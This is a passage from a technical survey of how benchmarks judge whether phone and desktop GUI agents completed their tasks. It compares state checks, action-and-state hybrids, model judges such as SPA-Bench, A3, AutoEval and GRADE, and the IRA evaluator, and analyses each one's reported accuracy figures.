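On a real phone, exact comparison would fail almost every run, since logs, caches and timestamps change even when the agent does nothing wrong. Researchers must therefore decide which parts of the state count. Ullrich and colleagues could do so because they designed the apps, and their main experiments use 15 simple tasks.

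MobileGym's code compares the state before and after each run, and each task's designer lists the changes that the task permits. The benchmark reports any other change as an unexpected side effect, separately from the success rate. Such side effects appeared in 4.7% to 14.5% of runs, depending on the agent. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus had fairly similar success rates, 52% and 46%, but Qwen3.6-Plus caused side effects about three times as often. A check for one change would have missed this difference, and an all-or-nothing comparison would have combined it with the success rate.

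### When researchers can't read the state

All of these methods need access to an app's state, which most popular apps don't provide. Wu and colleagues note that adb and the accessibility tree reveal little about internal data such as account balances and orders. Some of that data is stored on the company's servers. Even if researchers could read it, they would need to reset it before each run, and they can't easily restore an old order history or undo a bank transfer.

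One solution is to change the app so that it reports success. AndroidEnv, the software that AndroidWorld uses to control the emulator, originally obtained its rewards this way. The method requires the app's source code, which the makers of commercial apps rarely share. WorkArena avoids the problem because ServiceNow researchers led the project and the company gives developers access to the database.

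Another solution is to write rules for what appears on the screen. According to Wu and colleagues, the MobileBench-OL benchmark does this for 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps on physical phones. Its rules find elements by their place in the screen's structure, and an unexpected pop-up or a small update can break them.

Web pages inside apps are especially difficult to check because the view hierarchy has gaps. AndroidWorld includes 92 tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small artificial web pages, and Rawles and colleagues found that the structured description of these pages was often incomplete. They could still check the tasks because each page, unlike a commercial website, contains its own code for detecting success. They built an app that displays the pages and passes the results to the benchmark.

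### Building apps that researchers can read

Wu and colleagues avoid the access problem by imitating the apps. MobileGym simulates an Android phone in a web browser, with 16 system apps and versions of 12 everyday apps, including WeChat, Alipay, Spotify and Reddit. The agent sees only screenshots, but the simulator stores everything the agent can change as JSON, a structured text format, so a program can read, set, copy or restore it. Large collections of posts and products stay in a separate read-only layer, which keeps comparisons between states small.

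This lets researchers test tasks that would be risky on a real account, such as transferring money or closing an account. They can also start many runs from the same state, which is useful for reinforcement learning. The checks supply the training reward, based on the fraction of the task's conditions that the agent met. If the agent reaches the goal but causes a side effect, it loses 20% of the reward.

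MobileGym even makes the agent's answers part of the simulated phone's state. When a task requires an answer, the agent has to open a form on the phone and enter the answer there. A temperature goes in a number field, so the code can compare numbers instead of deciding whether "34 degrees" and "about 34 Celsius" mean the same thing. The agent gets 15 extra steps to fill in the form, but it fails if it types "34°C" into the number field.

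The answer form may penalise agents that find the answer but have trouble submitting it. On 12 tasks that used the form, a small model succeeded in 2% of simulated runs but on 25% of the tasks on a real phone, where it could answer in free text. The researchers chose these tasks partly for the model's failures in the simulator, which may exaggerate the gap.

A simulated app is useful only if it closely resembles the real one. To test this, Wu and colleagues trained the same small model in MobileGym and compared its performance there and on a real phone, before and after training. On 59 tasks, its success rate rose from 33.9% to 76.7% in the simulator and from 32.2% to 72.9% on the phone. The close agreement is encouraging, but the tasks weren't a random sample, because they came from those the model had passed in at least two of four simulated runs, either before or after training. The researchers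 also tried 15 of the tasks that the model had nearly always failed in the simulator, and it failed all of them on the phone.

MobileGym covers only the main features of each app, and it leaves out changing recommendations, fraud checks and delays unless someone adds them to the simulated state. Such details can matter, as in one real-phone run where the agent had to post in a Reddit community that required a tag on every post, a condition it hadn't encountered in training. Before training, the model kept tapping the greyed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps. The trained model added the missing tag and published the post.

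## The case for combining actions and states

Action matching and state checks tend to make different errors. Matching an agent's actions to a demonstration penalises valid routes that nobody recorded. Checking the final screen allows any route but can miss anything the screen doesn't show. A hybrid detector checks the state for the right result and uses the actions to fill in what the state leaves out.

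The final screen may not show everything needed to judge success, for two reasons. The app may respond to a tap without a lasting visible change, as when it saves a note and keeps the editing page open. Or the agent may have met a requirement earlier and moved on to another screen. In one SPA-Bench task for the BBC News app, the agent has to change the text size to "Larger", save an article and then open the list of saved items. That list can show that the article was saved, but it doesn't show the text size setting.

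A coded check could often settle both cases by reading the app's stored data. Combining actions and states is most useful when that data can't be read, as is usually true of commercial apps. Three benchmarks from 2024 combine them. MobileAgentBench uses code, LlamaTouch uses annotated screens, and SPA-Bench leaves the final decision to a model.

### Waiting for the tap on "Save"

*MobileAgentBench* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 100 tasks in ten open-source Android apps. Each task has a Python file that defines success, mostly by what the view hierarchy must contain. If the task is to open the settings page, for example, the agent succeeds as soon as that page is on top, even if it opened several wrong pages first.

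Saving a note is harder to check. When the agent taps "Save", the app may show a brief alert and stay on the same page, so the view hierarchy can be the same before and after. The benchmark can't close the note and reopen it, as a person would, because it checks for success while the agent is still working, and opening another page could disrupt the agent's next action.

Wang and colleagues judge runs in progress, both to count the steps the agent needed and because some agents don't stop when they have finished. AppAgent had the highest success rate of the five agents they tested, but in 40% of its successful runs it carried on after completing the task.

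The researchers solved this by building an app that receives event notifications from Android's Accessibility Service and forwards them to the benchmark. The service, designed to help people with disabilities, can notify an app when someone clicks a button or a window changes. For example, when the task is to create a calendar entry called "Laundry", the benchmark checks that the name box contains that word and detects a click on the save button.

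An event is better evidence than the coordinates of a tap. Developers can make a button respond to touches slightly outside its visible border, so a program that compares coordinates with the border would miss a tap that the app accepted. Android determines which element receives a touch, so the event identifies the button that the agent pressed.

The same method would suit a clock app that keeps the editing screen open after saving an alarm. A version for the 6:00 PM alarm might look like this:

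```
ready = false

when the screen changes:
    ready = (hour is 6) and ("PM" is selected)

when "Save" is clicked:
    if ready:
        return success
```

The table shows how this check would treat five agents.

| What the agent does | Screen shows 6:00 PM at some point | "Save" event | Verdict | Right alarm set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses 6:00 PM and saves | Yes | Yes | Pass | Yes |
| Chooses 6:00 PM, but its tap misses "Save" | Yes | No | Fail | No |
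| Saves 6:00 AM, then selects "PM" without saving | Yes | Yes | Fail | No |
| Chooses 6:00 PM and presses Back, which also saves | Yes | No | Fail | Yes |
| Saves 6:00 PM, then changes it to 6:00 AM and saves again | Yes | Yes | Pass | No |

A check that combines actions and states tests only what the screen shows when the agent clicks the save button, so the agent can select "6" and "PM" in either order, or tap "PM" twice. The check fails an agent whose tap missed the button, which a check on the screen alone would pass. It also fails an agent that saved before the screen showed the right time.

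However, requiring a particular action reintroduces some of the problems of action matching. If the check requires a click on "Save", an agent that saves the alarm by pressing Back fails. The last agent passes because the check reports success at the first correct save and ignores later actions. A benchmark that evaluates runs in progress needs a rule for whether later actions can overturn a success.

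Wang and colleagues acknowledge two other limitations. Someone has to write code for every task, which is hard without a technical background. UIAutomator, the tool that reads the view hierarchy, works only when an app's main thread is free, so it fails on screens with constant animation or video. This problem doesn't arise in their ten simple apps, but it would in many popular ones.

### Marking the states that matter

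LlamaTouch uses an annotated demonstration of each task instead of task-specific code. Its 496 tasks cover 57 apps, including commercial ones such as Expedia and Instagram. Six of the researchers completed the tasks by the simplest route they could find, while software recorded each action, screenshot and view hierarchy, along with the current activity (Android's name for the part of an app that provides a particular screen).

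The annotators then marked the essential states. Their annotation tool numbers every element in a screenshot, and the annotator chooses the elements that matter and attaches a keyword to each. For a task to empty a Best Buy shopping cart, the annotator marked the text "Your cart is empty" and another piece of text that identifies the cart page. Both had to match exactly. If one annotator couldn't decide what to mark, at least three had to agree.

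Zhang and colleagues provide nine keywords, which the table groups by what they check.

| Keyword | What the agent's run must show | Uses in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| `exact`, `exclude` | An identical element, or its absence | 698 |
| `activity` | The same activity | 490 |
| `click` | A tap on the same element | 98 |
| `fuzzy`, for a text box | Text with a similar meaning | 51 |
| `fuzzy`, for a whole screen | A screen with similar content | 31 |
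| `installed`, `uninstalled` | Whether an app is on the phone | 10 |
| `type` | The same typed text | 1 |

The agent runs on a live phone or emulator, and the program then compares its trajectory with the annotations:

1. It takes the first essential state and looks for a screen in the run with the same activity. The main settings page and the Wi-Fi page, for example, have different activity names.
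2. Some apps use one activity for several pages, so the program may also have to compare the content of the two screens. It converts each view hierarchy into simplified HTML and calculates a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The screens match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.85.
3. Once it has a matching screen, it checks the marked elements. An `exact` match requires every attribute to be the same, including the element's type, its text and whether it is selected. A `fuzzy` match compares embeddings, so that "Excel" can match "Microsoft Excel".
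4. It checks any required actions and system states. For a click, it compares the positions of the two elements in the view hierarchy rather than the coordinates of the taps. For an installation, it consults the list of apps recorded at the end of the run.
5. It repeats this for the remaining essential states. The run succeeds if it matches all of them in order.

The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

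cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The threshold has to be loose enough to accept a shop's page after its recommendations change, but strict enough to distinguish it from other pages in the same app.

For the 6:00 PM alarm, an annotator could mark the activity of the alarm list, the text "6:00 PM" and the "on" position of the switch beside it. Any order of taps would pass, even with a detour through another app. If the clock app closed after saving without showing the list, the annotator could instead mark the time on the editing screen and a `click` on "Save".

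The matching screen doesn't have to be the last one. An agent that sets the alarm, views the list and then deletes the alarm would still pass unless the annotator marked something that ruled this out. In 441 of the 496 tasks, the annotated states all appear on a single screen, so the program checks the result of most tasks at only one point.

LlamaTouch combines action and state checks in nearly a fifth of its tasks, the 93 that require at least one click. SPA-Bench labels LlamaTouch "State only", which fits most of LlamaTouch's annotations, since only 99 of the 1,379 concern actions. Zhang and colleagues say they sometimes need an action because the screen doesn't provide enough evidence, and MobileAgentBench detects clicks for the same reason.

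It's hard to tell how much the actions help. The complete algorithm agreed with human raters on 95% of runs. When the researchers turned off every kind of exact matching, including clicks, agreement fell to 19%, because the algorithm passed 87% of runs and the raters passed only 6%. Restoring only the activity check raised agreement to 82%, and restoring only the element check raised it to 88%, while restoring only the action check left it at 19%. But the researchers never removed only the action check from the complete algorithm, which would have been a better test of what that check adds.

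Required actions can also cause false negatives. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the task is to delete YouTube through the Google Play Store, and the annotator marks a click on "Uninstall" as essential. If YouTube isn't installed at the start, the agent can't click "Uninstall", and the program marks the run as a failure even though the app is absent. An `uninstalled` check would correctly mark the run as a success.

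MobileAgentBench raises a different objection, that LlamaTouch has to infer which element a tap landed on. Comparing positions in the view hierarchy makes LlamaTouch more tolerant of where on a button the agent taps. But it doesn't solve the problem of buttons that respond to taps outside their visible borders, because LlamaTouch must identify the button before it can compare positions.

### Filtering by text before asking a model

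SPA-Bench detects success without task-specific code or the view hierarchy. For tasks within a single app, Chen and colleagues use a text check that needs little compute, followed by a vision-language model. Annotators first give each task a few key components, which are pieces of text that must appear on the final screen if the agent succeeded. For an Airbnb search for a one-adult stay near Wembley Stadium, these are "1", "guest", "wembley" and "stadium".

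The detector then works as follows:

1. Text recognition software reads the last screenshot, and the program converts the text to lower case and joins it together.
2. The program looks for the key components in this text. If they aren't there, it moves back one screenshot and tries again.
3. If it reaches the first screenshot without a match, it marks the run as a failure and doesn't call the model.
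4. If it finds a match, GPT-4o receives the task description, the screenshots and the agent's actions, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

Searching backwards helps when an agent finishes the task and then leaves the page. It also makes the text check lenient, because the right words only have to appear at some point in the run.

The key components can also be very loose. The only one for the task "Set an alarm for 8am" is "8", so an alarm for 8:00 PM would pass the text check, and an "8" elsewhere on the screen might be enough. A mistaken pass does little harm because the run must still pass the model's evaluation. A mistaken rejection is more serious because the run never reaches the model. If the key component for the 6:00 PM alarm were "6", a correct run could fail on a phone that displayed the time as 18:00.

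Detailed instructions require the judging model to accept subtasks in any order unless one depends on another, and to count those the agent completed midway through the run. A mistake doesn't matter if the agent later corrects it fully. But if the task asks for a filter, the agent must use the app's filter feature rather than add the criterion to its search terms. A list of suitable products isn't enough, because this rule concerns how the agent got the results.

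A red dot on a screenshot shows the model where the agent tapped. The model receives further details of the actions either as text in the prompt or in a white strip attached to the image.

To validate the pipeline, Chen and colleagues compared its verdicts with human judgments of two agents in each language. They tried six settings, which varied whether and how the model received the actions, and whether it had to explain its verdict. The table shows the results for the best setting in each language and the results when they removed parts of the evidence.

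| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the full pipeline | 0.926 | 0.884 |
| F1 without the text check | 0.920 | 0.771 |
| Best F1 when the model doesn't see the actions | 0.922 | 0.879 |
| Model calls avoided by the text check | 31.3% | 67.0% |

Removing the text check lowered F1 by 0.113 on the Chinese tasks, compared with 0.006 on the English ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's weaker judgment on the Chinese tasks. A simple search for the right words prevented many of the model's errors.

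The actions made much less difference. Adding them improved F1 by 0.004 in English and 0.005 in Chinese over the best setting without them, and some ways of presenting them made the result worse. Chen and colleagues found that longer prompts sometimes led the model to hallucinate. The model also sees the screenshots from the whole run, which already show the effects of most actions. The results therefore support combining a text check with a model more clearly than combining states with actions.

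The reported F1 scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of six settings using the same comparison they report. The share of model calls avoided depends on which agents they tested. One of the two agents in the Chinese comparison, CogAgent, completed fewer than 3% of the Chinese tasks, so the text check had many failed runs to reject. If an agent completed 90% of its tasks, the check could avoid at most 10% of model calls without rejecting correct runs.

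### Checking tasks that span several apps

SPA-Bench has a separate pipeline for its 40 cross-app tasks, which have no key components because they can end in too many ways. One task is to choose a horror film in Chrome, invite a friend on Instagram and set a reminder in the Clock app. The runs are also longer, so Chen and colleagues divide them into parts that the model can check separately.

Another task asks the agent to find the date of the next Winter Olympics opening ceremony in Chrome and then set a reminder for that date in Calendar. The pipeline would handle it like this:

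1. Before any agent attempts the task, a model divides it into subtasks, one for each visit to an app, and a person reviews them. Here, the agent has to find the date in Chrome and set the reminder in Calendar. The Chrome subtask produces a piece of information that the Calendar subtask needs.
2. After the run, a model receives the screenshots and the ordered list of apps, and decides which screenshots belong to each app. If an app is missing or the order is wrong, the run fails.
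3. The judge from the single-app pipeline checks the Chrome subtask, using only the screenshots and actions from that part of the run.
4. If the subtask passes, another model summarises the information that the agent found, including the date.
5. The judge uses this summary to check the Calendar subtask. The run succeeds only if every subtask passes, and the pipeline stops at the first failure.

The Calendar screenshots can't show whether the agent chose the right date, so the judge has to compare the reminder with the date carried forward in the summary. If that date is wrong, the judge could reject a correct reminder or accept an incorrect one.

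Requiring a fixed order of apps makes the cross-app pipeline less flexible than the single-app one. One SPA-Bench task is to turn on Data Saver in Settings and set an alarm for 6:00 AM in Clock. An agent that set the alarm first would leave the phone in the same state, but the pipeline would mark the run as a failure because the apps were used out of order.

Chen and colleagues tested this pipeline on 80 runs per language (four agents on 20 tasks each) and report F1 scores of 0.833 in English and 0.857 in Chinese. Over 90% of the cases are true negatives, so both scores depend on a few successes.

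By the published success rates, which come from the pipeline itself, the four agents succeeded in six of the 80 English runs and four of the 80 Chinese runs. If the validation used the same runs, only one set of counts fits each F1 score:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 5 | 3 |
| False positives | 1 | 1 |
| False negatives | 1 | 0 |
| True negatives | 73 | 76 |
| F1 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
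| F1 with one more false positive | 0.769 | 0.750 |

A single extra mistake would lower the English score by 0.06 and the Chinese score by 0.11. These figures show that the pipeline could recognise most failures by agents that nearly always failed, but they are weak evidence of how well it would judge agents that often succeed.

### How much human input the pipeline needs

Chen and colleagues write that their pipeline can be applied to new tasks "without requiring human inputs", and they contrast it with benchmarks that rely on hand-crafted validation. Nobody has to write a program for each task, but people chose the key components for all 300 single-app tasks and checked one another's work, and people reviewed the subtasks for the cross-app tasks.

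Choosing the word "sunglasses" for a shopping task requires no programming and is much easier than writing a function that reads the shop's database, but someone still has to do it for each new task. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluation methods, listing key components as SPA-Bench's human annotation and rating the benchmark's scalability to new tasks as "Medium".

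The claim is more accurate if limited to the model judge. Chen and colleagues tested the judge on ten open-ended tasks with no obvious key components, such as "My car is low on gas, and I'm also feeling hungry." Across 70 runs by seven agents, the judge produced 22 true positives, 44 true negatives, two false positives and two false negatives, for an F1 of 0.917. This is encouraging, but all the tasks were in English, where removing the text check had made little difference.

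When Wang, Gu and colleagues later compared judges on other benchmarks, they had to drop SPA-Bench's text check and use only its model stage, because those benchmarks' tasks had no key components. On their 931 human-labelled trajectories, the model stage's accuracy ranged from 80.1% with Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 90.6% with GPT-5-mini. A simpler judge, which received the actions and up to 48 screenshots, did slightly better with all five models they tried. SPA-Bench's detailed instructions therefore don't seem to give it an advantage without the text check.

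Yang and colleagues got worse results with a fully automated version of SPA-Bench's detector. On 116 AndroidWorld runs, its F1 was 0.623 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.750 with GPT-4o. It recognised most successes but also passed many failed runs. The runs came from one agent that failed more than three quarters of the tasks, so a lenient judge had many chances to produce false positives. Yang and colleagues were also testing a rival method of their own. Even so, the pattern is consistent with the earlier Chinese results, in which the text check seemed to compensate for the model's mistakes.

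A new benchmark could have a model write the key components or essential states, as the phone benchmark A3 does for its essential states. This would remove most of the human work, but a poorly chosen component could then cause correct runs to be marked as failures without anyone noticing.

### How later benchmarks combine the evidence

The SPA-Bench validation results date from 2024, when GPT-4o was the judge and the best agent completed 64% of the English single-app tasks. Both agents and judges have improved since, so the results mainly show how the design performed then.

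Some researchers still use the original pipeline. *From Interaction to Capability* (October 2026) uses SPA-Bench's official single-app evaluator on the 50 hardest English single-app tasks, with the text check first and the agent's actions included in the evidence. Researchers have used the cross-app pipeline less regularly. *Agent-SAMA* (2025) reports results on SPA-Bench's 20 English cross-app tasks, but its researchers scored the runs by hand with a rubric, reasoning that app tasks don't always have a strict pass or fail.

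Newer detectors still combine actions and states but often turn the actions into text first. *MAS-Bench* (2025), which tests agents that can use shortcuts as well as the screen, has a cheaper model describe each action and the resulting change. A more capable model then uses the descriptions and the final screenshot to judge whether the task succeeded. On 278 trajectories with human labels, this method had an F1 of 96.3% and a precision of 98.1%, which implies a recall of about 95%. The method needs no key components, and the second model doesn't have to examine every screenshot.

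*ProBench* (2025) normally gives its evaluator the instruction and the final screenshot. If the task depends on how the agent reached the result, it adds a description of the steps, drawn from either structured screen data or a model's summary. This avoids giving the evaluator a long history when the last screen is enough, but someone has to identify the tasks that need more. *AndroidDaily* (2026) also combines a model judge with a record of the agent's progress.

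Yang and colleagues use a similar two-stage method called CRATE. For each step, a model receives the action and the screen before it, describes any relevant evidence and infers what the action will do. It then lists the conditions in the instruction and checks them against these descriptions and the final screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, CRATE had an F1 of 0.833 on the same AndroidWorld runs, compared with 0.623 for their version of SPA-Bench's detector.

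CRATE's step descriptions are predictions, because the model doesn't see the screen that follows the action. If an agent's tap just misses "Save", the model might still write that the agent saved the alarm. The description of the next screen or the final screenshot could reveal the mistake, but only if the app shows whether it saved the alarm. MobileAgentBench's click events would reveal the missed tap even if the screen looked the same either way.

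## The case for letting a model judge or gather the evidence

The phone benchmark *AndroidDaily* has 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps, including shopping, transport and short-video apps. Its developers argue that code can't judge such tasks reliably, partly because the apps hide their internal state and because a request like "play something funny" has many good outcomes.

In *A3*, Chai, Li and colleagues (2025) tried writing code to check success on 201 tasks in 20 popular apps with live content. Most of their functions compared elements in the view hierarchy with expected values. They found it hard to anticipate everything that could happen in a run. For example, a pop-up that appeared after the agent had finished could hide the element the function needed to check. A person could usually tell from the earlier screens that the agent had succeeded, so the team built a second evaluator that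 uses commercial language models.

Researchers can avoid the problem by simulating the apps, as MobileGym does, but then they test agents on copies. To test agents on the real apps without human raters, they have little alternative to a model's judgment. How far they can trust that judgment depends on the model and the evidence it receives.

### Checking a run against a list of conditions

The simplest A3 judge sees only the final screen, which is enough for a task like opening CNN's notification page. A second version merges all the screenshots into one image, but Chai and colleagues found that the image became too compressed once a run had six or more states. Their most thorough version uses essential states:

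1. A person or GPT-4o divides the task into essential states. For the task "Open Gmail and select the 'Draft' folder", these are that Gmail is open and that the folder is selected.
2. A window slides along the run, a few screens at a time. At each position, the judge receives the screenshots and their structured descriptions, and lists the essential states that the agent has achieved.
3. The program collects these states. The run succeeds if the collection is complete by the end.

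The judge therefore never has to examine a long run all at once, and the share of states achieved gives a partial score. But the program never removes states from the collection, so an agent that later undoes its work may still pass, as with LlamaTouch.

Chai and colleagues compared the verdicts of three models with human verdicts on 50 tasks. GPT-4o was right on 86%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 82% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 80%. The researchers estimate that a vote among the three would be right over 92% of the time, and call this conservative. A majority vote would reach 92.1% if the models' errors were independent, but voting helps less if all three misjudge the same screens.

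In the main experiments, the model verdicts matched human ones on 93% to 96% of tasks, depending on the agent, and the coded functions did equally well. High agreement was easier to reach because most runs failed. The judges marked only 4% of the weakest agent's runs as successes, so a detector that labeled every run a failure would have scored about 96%. The 93% agreement for the strongest agent, UI-TARS, is more informative because the same detector would have scored roughly 80% on its runs.

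Developers can also fine-tune a smaller model to act as the judge. *MobileRL* (2025) describes one for AndroidLab, a phone benchmark with no coded checks for its training tasks. The researchers labeled each training run by majority vote of three scores from strong commercial models. They then fine-tuned GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a small vision-language model, on several thousand examples. The best version was 86% accurate on 1,000 runs with verified labels, but this figure may be slightly high because the researchers used the same runs to choose that version.

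### Having a model write the conditions

*AutoEval* (Sun, Hua and Xia, 2025) automates both the list of conditions and the judging. Given a task, a language model writes a list of "substates". A page substate requires a certain page to be visible, and a unit substate requires something on that page, such as a search bar containing the right text. For the 6:00 PM alarm, the page substate might require the new-alarm screen, and the unit substate might require that screen to show the right time.

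The judge has three parts. The Capturer, a vision-language model, describes each screenshot in words. The Reasoner, a language model, compares the description with the outstanding substates and marks each one "success" or "uncertain". The Checker makes sure a unit substate succeeds only if its page does too. An uncertain substate remains outstanding for the next screenshot.

Describing the screenshots in words can lose information. In one case, the Capturer didn't mention a visible "Sort" button, so the Reasoner couldn't confirm that the button was there. The Reasoner also makes mistakes. It once failed to infer that a list was in ascending order even though nobody had selected descending order.

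To test the generated lists, Sun and colleagues wrote their own substates for 93 AndroidLab tasks. GPT-4o's lists covered 93% of these substates. About 10% of GPT-4o's substates were redundant, another 10% were necessary only on some routes, and 1.6% were invalid, for example because they described a page that didn't exist. Chai and colleagues had found GPT-4o's essential states correct for all 30 tasks they checked, but they may have applied a looser standard.

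Like action matching, the route-dependent substates can penalize an agent for completing a task in a different way. Sun and colleagues count a task as complete only if every substate succeeds, so an agent that opens a video from YouTube's home page could fail for never visiting the search page. If these substates were spread at random, about 40% of five-item lists would contain at least one. A single invalid substate would also make a task impossible to pass, although Sun and colleagues write that invalid substates don't affect the evaluation because the judge always marks them uncertain.

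The judge was right about individual substates up to 94.35% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would judge all five substates of a task correctly about 75% of the time. Some of those errors wouldn't change the task's verdict, since an agent that fails one substate fails the task whatever the judge decides about the others. Even so, the 94.35% figure isn't comparable with the accuracy of a judge that decides whole tasks.

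### Guidelines for open-ended tasks

*AndroidDaily* gives its judge, GRADE, written guidelines in three tiers for each task. An invented task will illustrate the tiers: "Compare these two phone cases and message Mia about the cheaper one."

| Tier | What it covers | Possible guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Necessary operations and constraints | The agent checks both prices and sends Mia a message |
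| Output quality | The content or final result the agent produces | The message names the cheaper case and gives its price correctly |
| Prohibitions | Actions the agent must avoid | The agent doesn't buy either case |

The third tier covers harmful side effects, which a list of goals would miss. *AndroidDaily* gives the example of an agent that completes a payment when the user asked only for a preview.

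GRADE works in two stages. It first goes through the run step by step and notes relevant facts, such as a price that disappears on the next screen. It discards uninformative steps and compiles the rest as evidence. It then checks this evidence against each tier and combines the results. An unresolved obstacle can cause the run to fail even if the agent seems to have met its obligations.

The developers tested GRADE on 879 runs that people had labelled in three rounds of review. With Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying model, GRADE agreed with the labels on 87.4% of the runs. The first stage alone reached 84.8%, and the second stage mainly reduced false positives, from 106 to 86.

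About 76% of the runs were failures, so accuracy alone is again an incomplete measure. GRADE recognised 188 of the 213 successful runs, a recall of 88%. But 86 of the 274 runs it marked as successes had failed, so its precision was 69%. Its kappa works out at about 0.69. The agents succeeded in 31% of these runs by GRADE's count, compared with 24% by the human labels.

The developers also put other models into the same procedure:

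| Model inside GRADE | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.4% | 86 | 25 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 84.2% | 121 | 18 |
| Seed1.8 | 83.7% | 105 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.6% | 151 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 279 | 23 |

GPT-4o, which SPA-Bench used as its judge, did worse than a detector that always answered "fail". All five models recognised most successes and differed mainly in how many failures they wrongly accepted as successes. The developers attribute most of these false positives to the model missing a small visual detail, such as the agent choosing the wrong item, and good guidelines can't make up for such misreadings of the screen.

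People overlook such details too. The developers asked five non-experts to judge 100 visually ambiguous runs. Each person agreed with the expert labels on 49% to 60% of runs without the guidelines, and on 56% to 67% with them. GRADE did better than all five, scoring 72% without the guidelines and 73% with them. At least on these hard cases, its advantage seems to come from examining the run systematically rather than from the three tiers.

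### Looking for evidence after the run

All of these judges depend on what the screen showed during the run, which may not include the result. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, let a model inspect the computer after the agent has finished. Their evaluator (IRA) works as follows:

1. It receives the instruction and the first and last screenshots, and proposes completion conditions C₁, …, C_N. Each should be strictly necessary for the task.
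2. For each condition, it decides what evidence it needs and chooses a tool. System tools run commands and read files. Application tools read documents, spreadsheets and presentations. GUI tools click, type and scroll.
3. It reads the result. If this doesn't settle the condition, it tries another source.
4. It sets yᵢ to 1 if it has explicit evidence that condition Cᵢ holds, and to 0 otherwise.
5. It averages these verdicts to get the reward, r = (y₁ + … + y_N) / N. The run counts as a success if r is greater than 0.8.

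In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an agent had to copy some values in a LibreOffice Calc spreadsheet and pad them with zeros to seven digits. The agent changed the file from the command line, and the open spreadsheet window didn't refresh. A judge using GPT-5.5 saw the old cells in the final screenshot and marked the run as a failure.

IRA, using the same model, opened the file instead. Its conditions might have been that every value was in the new column and that each had seven digits. If the file had 0001234 where the original value was 1234, and the other rows were padded the same way, both conditions would hold, so the average would be 1 and the run would correctly pass.

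The 0.8 threshold can make the test more lenient when the list of conditions is longer. With five conditions or fewer, all of them must hold, because four out of five is exactly 0.8 and the score must exceed that. With six, one can fail, since 5/6 is about 0.83. If the evaluator divided an email task into six conditions, an email to the wrong person could pass.

### How well IRA performs

Shi and colleagues built GUI-RewardBench to test evaluators on 321 runs by two agents on Ubuntu desktops. They replayed each recorded run several times and kept those that ended in a fairly stable state. The tasks cover ten application categories. In 192 runs, the evidence is in a file the agent had to produce, and in 89 it is in a setting or other hidden state. Only the remaining 40 can usually be judged from the screen, so the benchmark strongly favours evaluators that can inspect the computer.

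The table compares the three versions of IRA with four earlier judges that see only the recorded run.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | 47.0% | 100.0% | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| ZeroGUI | 67.6% | 77.2% | 55.6% | 0.65 |
| DigiRL | 78.5% | 93.2% | 64.3% | 0.76 |
| DistRL | 78.8% | 92.6% | 65.5% | 0.77 |
| IRA with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85.0% | 88.7% | 79.6% | 0.84 |
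| IRA with GPT-5.4 | 85.4% | 94.0% | 76.2% | 0.84 |
| IRA with GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 93.7% | 77.6% | 0.85 |

With GPT-5.5, IRA was about eight percentage points more accurate than DistRL, the best of the other judges. The two had similar precision, but IRA recognised 78% of successful runs, compared with DistRL's 66%. Inspecting the computer mainly helped IRA confirm successes that the screenshots didn't show.

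IRA still rejected more than a fifth of the successful runs. It is instructed to treat anything it can't verify as not done, which keeps false positives low but lowers recall. Shi and colleagues trace most of its remaining errors to the proposed conditions, which were sometimes too literal, were at the wrong level of detail, or didn't require a change to last.

In an ablation, the same models judged from the first and last screenshots alone. GPT-5.5 was 78.5% accurate, GPT-5.4 76.3% and Qwen 78.8%. The full method added between 6 and 9 points, so the gain doesn't come simply from using a stronger model.

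Letting the models operate the interface, without IRA's procedure or its other tools, improved both precision and recall for the two GPT models. Qwen's precision rose but its recall fell sharply. When Qwen got lost in the interface and found no evidence, it apparently concluded that the agent had failed. Its recall recovered with the full method, which adds explicit conditions, commands and file readers, so it's unclear from the ablation which of these helped most.

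The GPT models rarely needed to click on anything. System commands made up 83% of GPT-5.5's tool calls, and GUI tools only 6%. Qwen used GUI tools for half of its calls and made about three times as many calls per task.

Shi and colleagues also tested IRA on tasks without coded checks. A language model wrote 855 variations on existing tasks, an agent attempted 100 of them, and people labelled the results:

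| | IRA: success | IRA: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human: success | 23 | 6 |
| Human: failure | 0 | 71 |

They agreed on 94% of runs, with a kappa of 0.84. In all six disagreements, IRA rejected a successful run, and five of the six were in LibreOffice. Its recall here was 79%, close to its recall on GUI-RewardBench.

IRA's mistakes did little harm when the researchers used its verdicts to train agents. An agent trained on OSWorld tasks with rewards from the coded checks reached a 34.9% success rate on that benchmark. With IRA's rewards on the same tasks it reached 34.0%, and with IRA's rewards on generated tasks it reached 33.5%. Developers could therefore train agents on tasks that have no coded check.

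### When inspection changes the result

An evaluator that can click and run commands can also change what it is judging. In one task, the agent had to copy a price from an image of a receipt into a document. IRA opened the image in a viewer and zoomed in to read the price. This changed the screen but not the image or the document, though a careless click in an open spreadsheet could do more damage.

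In GUI-RewardBench, coded checks determine the correct labels after the evaluator has finished, which complicates the results. They imply that 171 runs were successful when the screenshot judges evaluated them, but only 152 when IRA did so with GPT-5.5, even though the recorded actions were the same. Shi and colleagues list imperfect replays, network variability and the evaluator's own actions among the possible causes.

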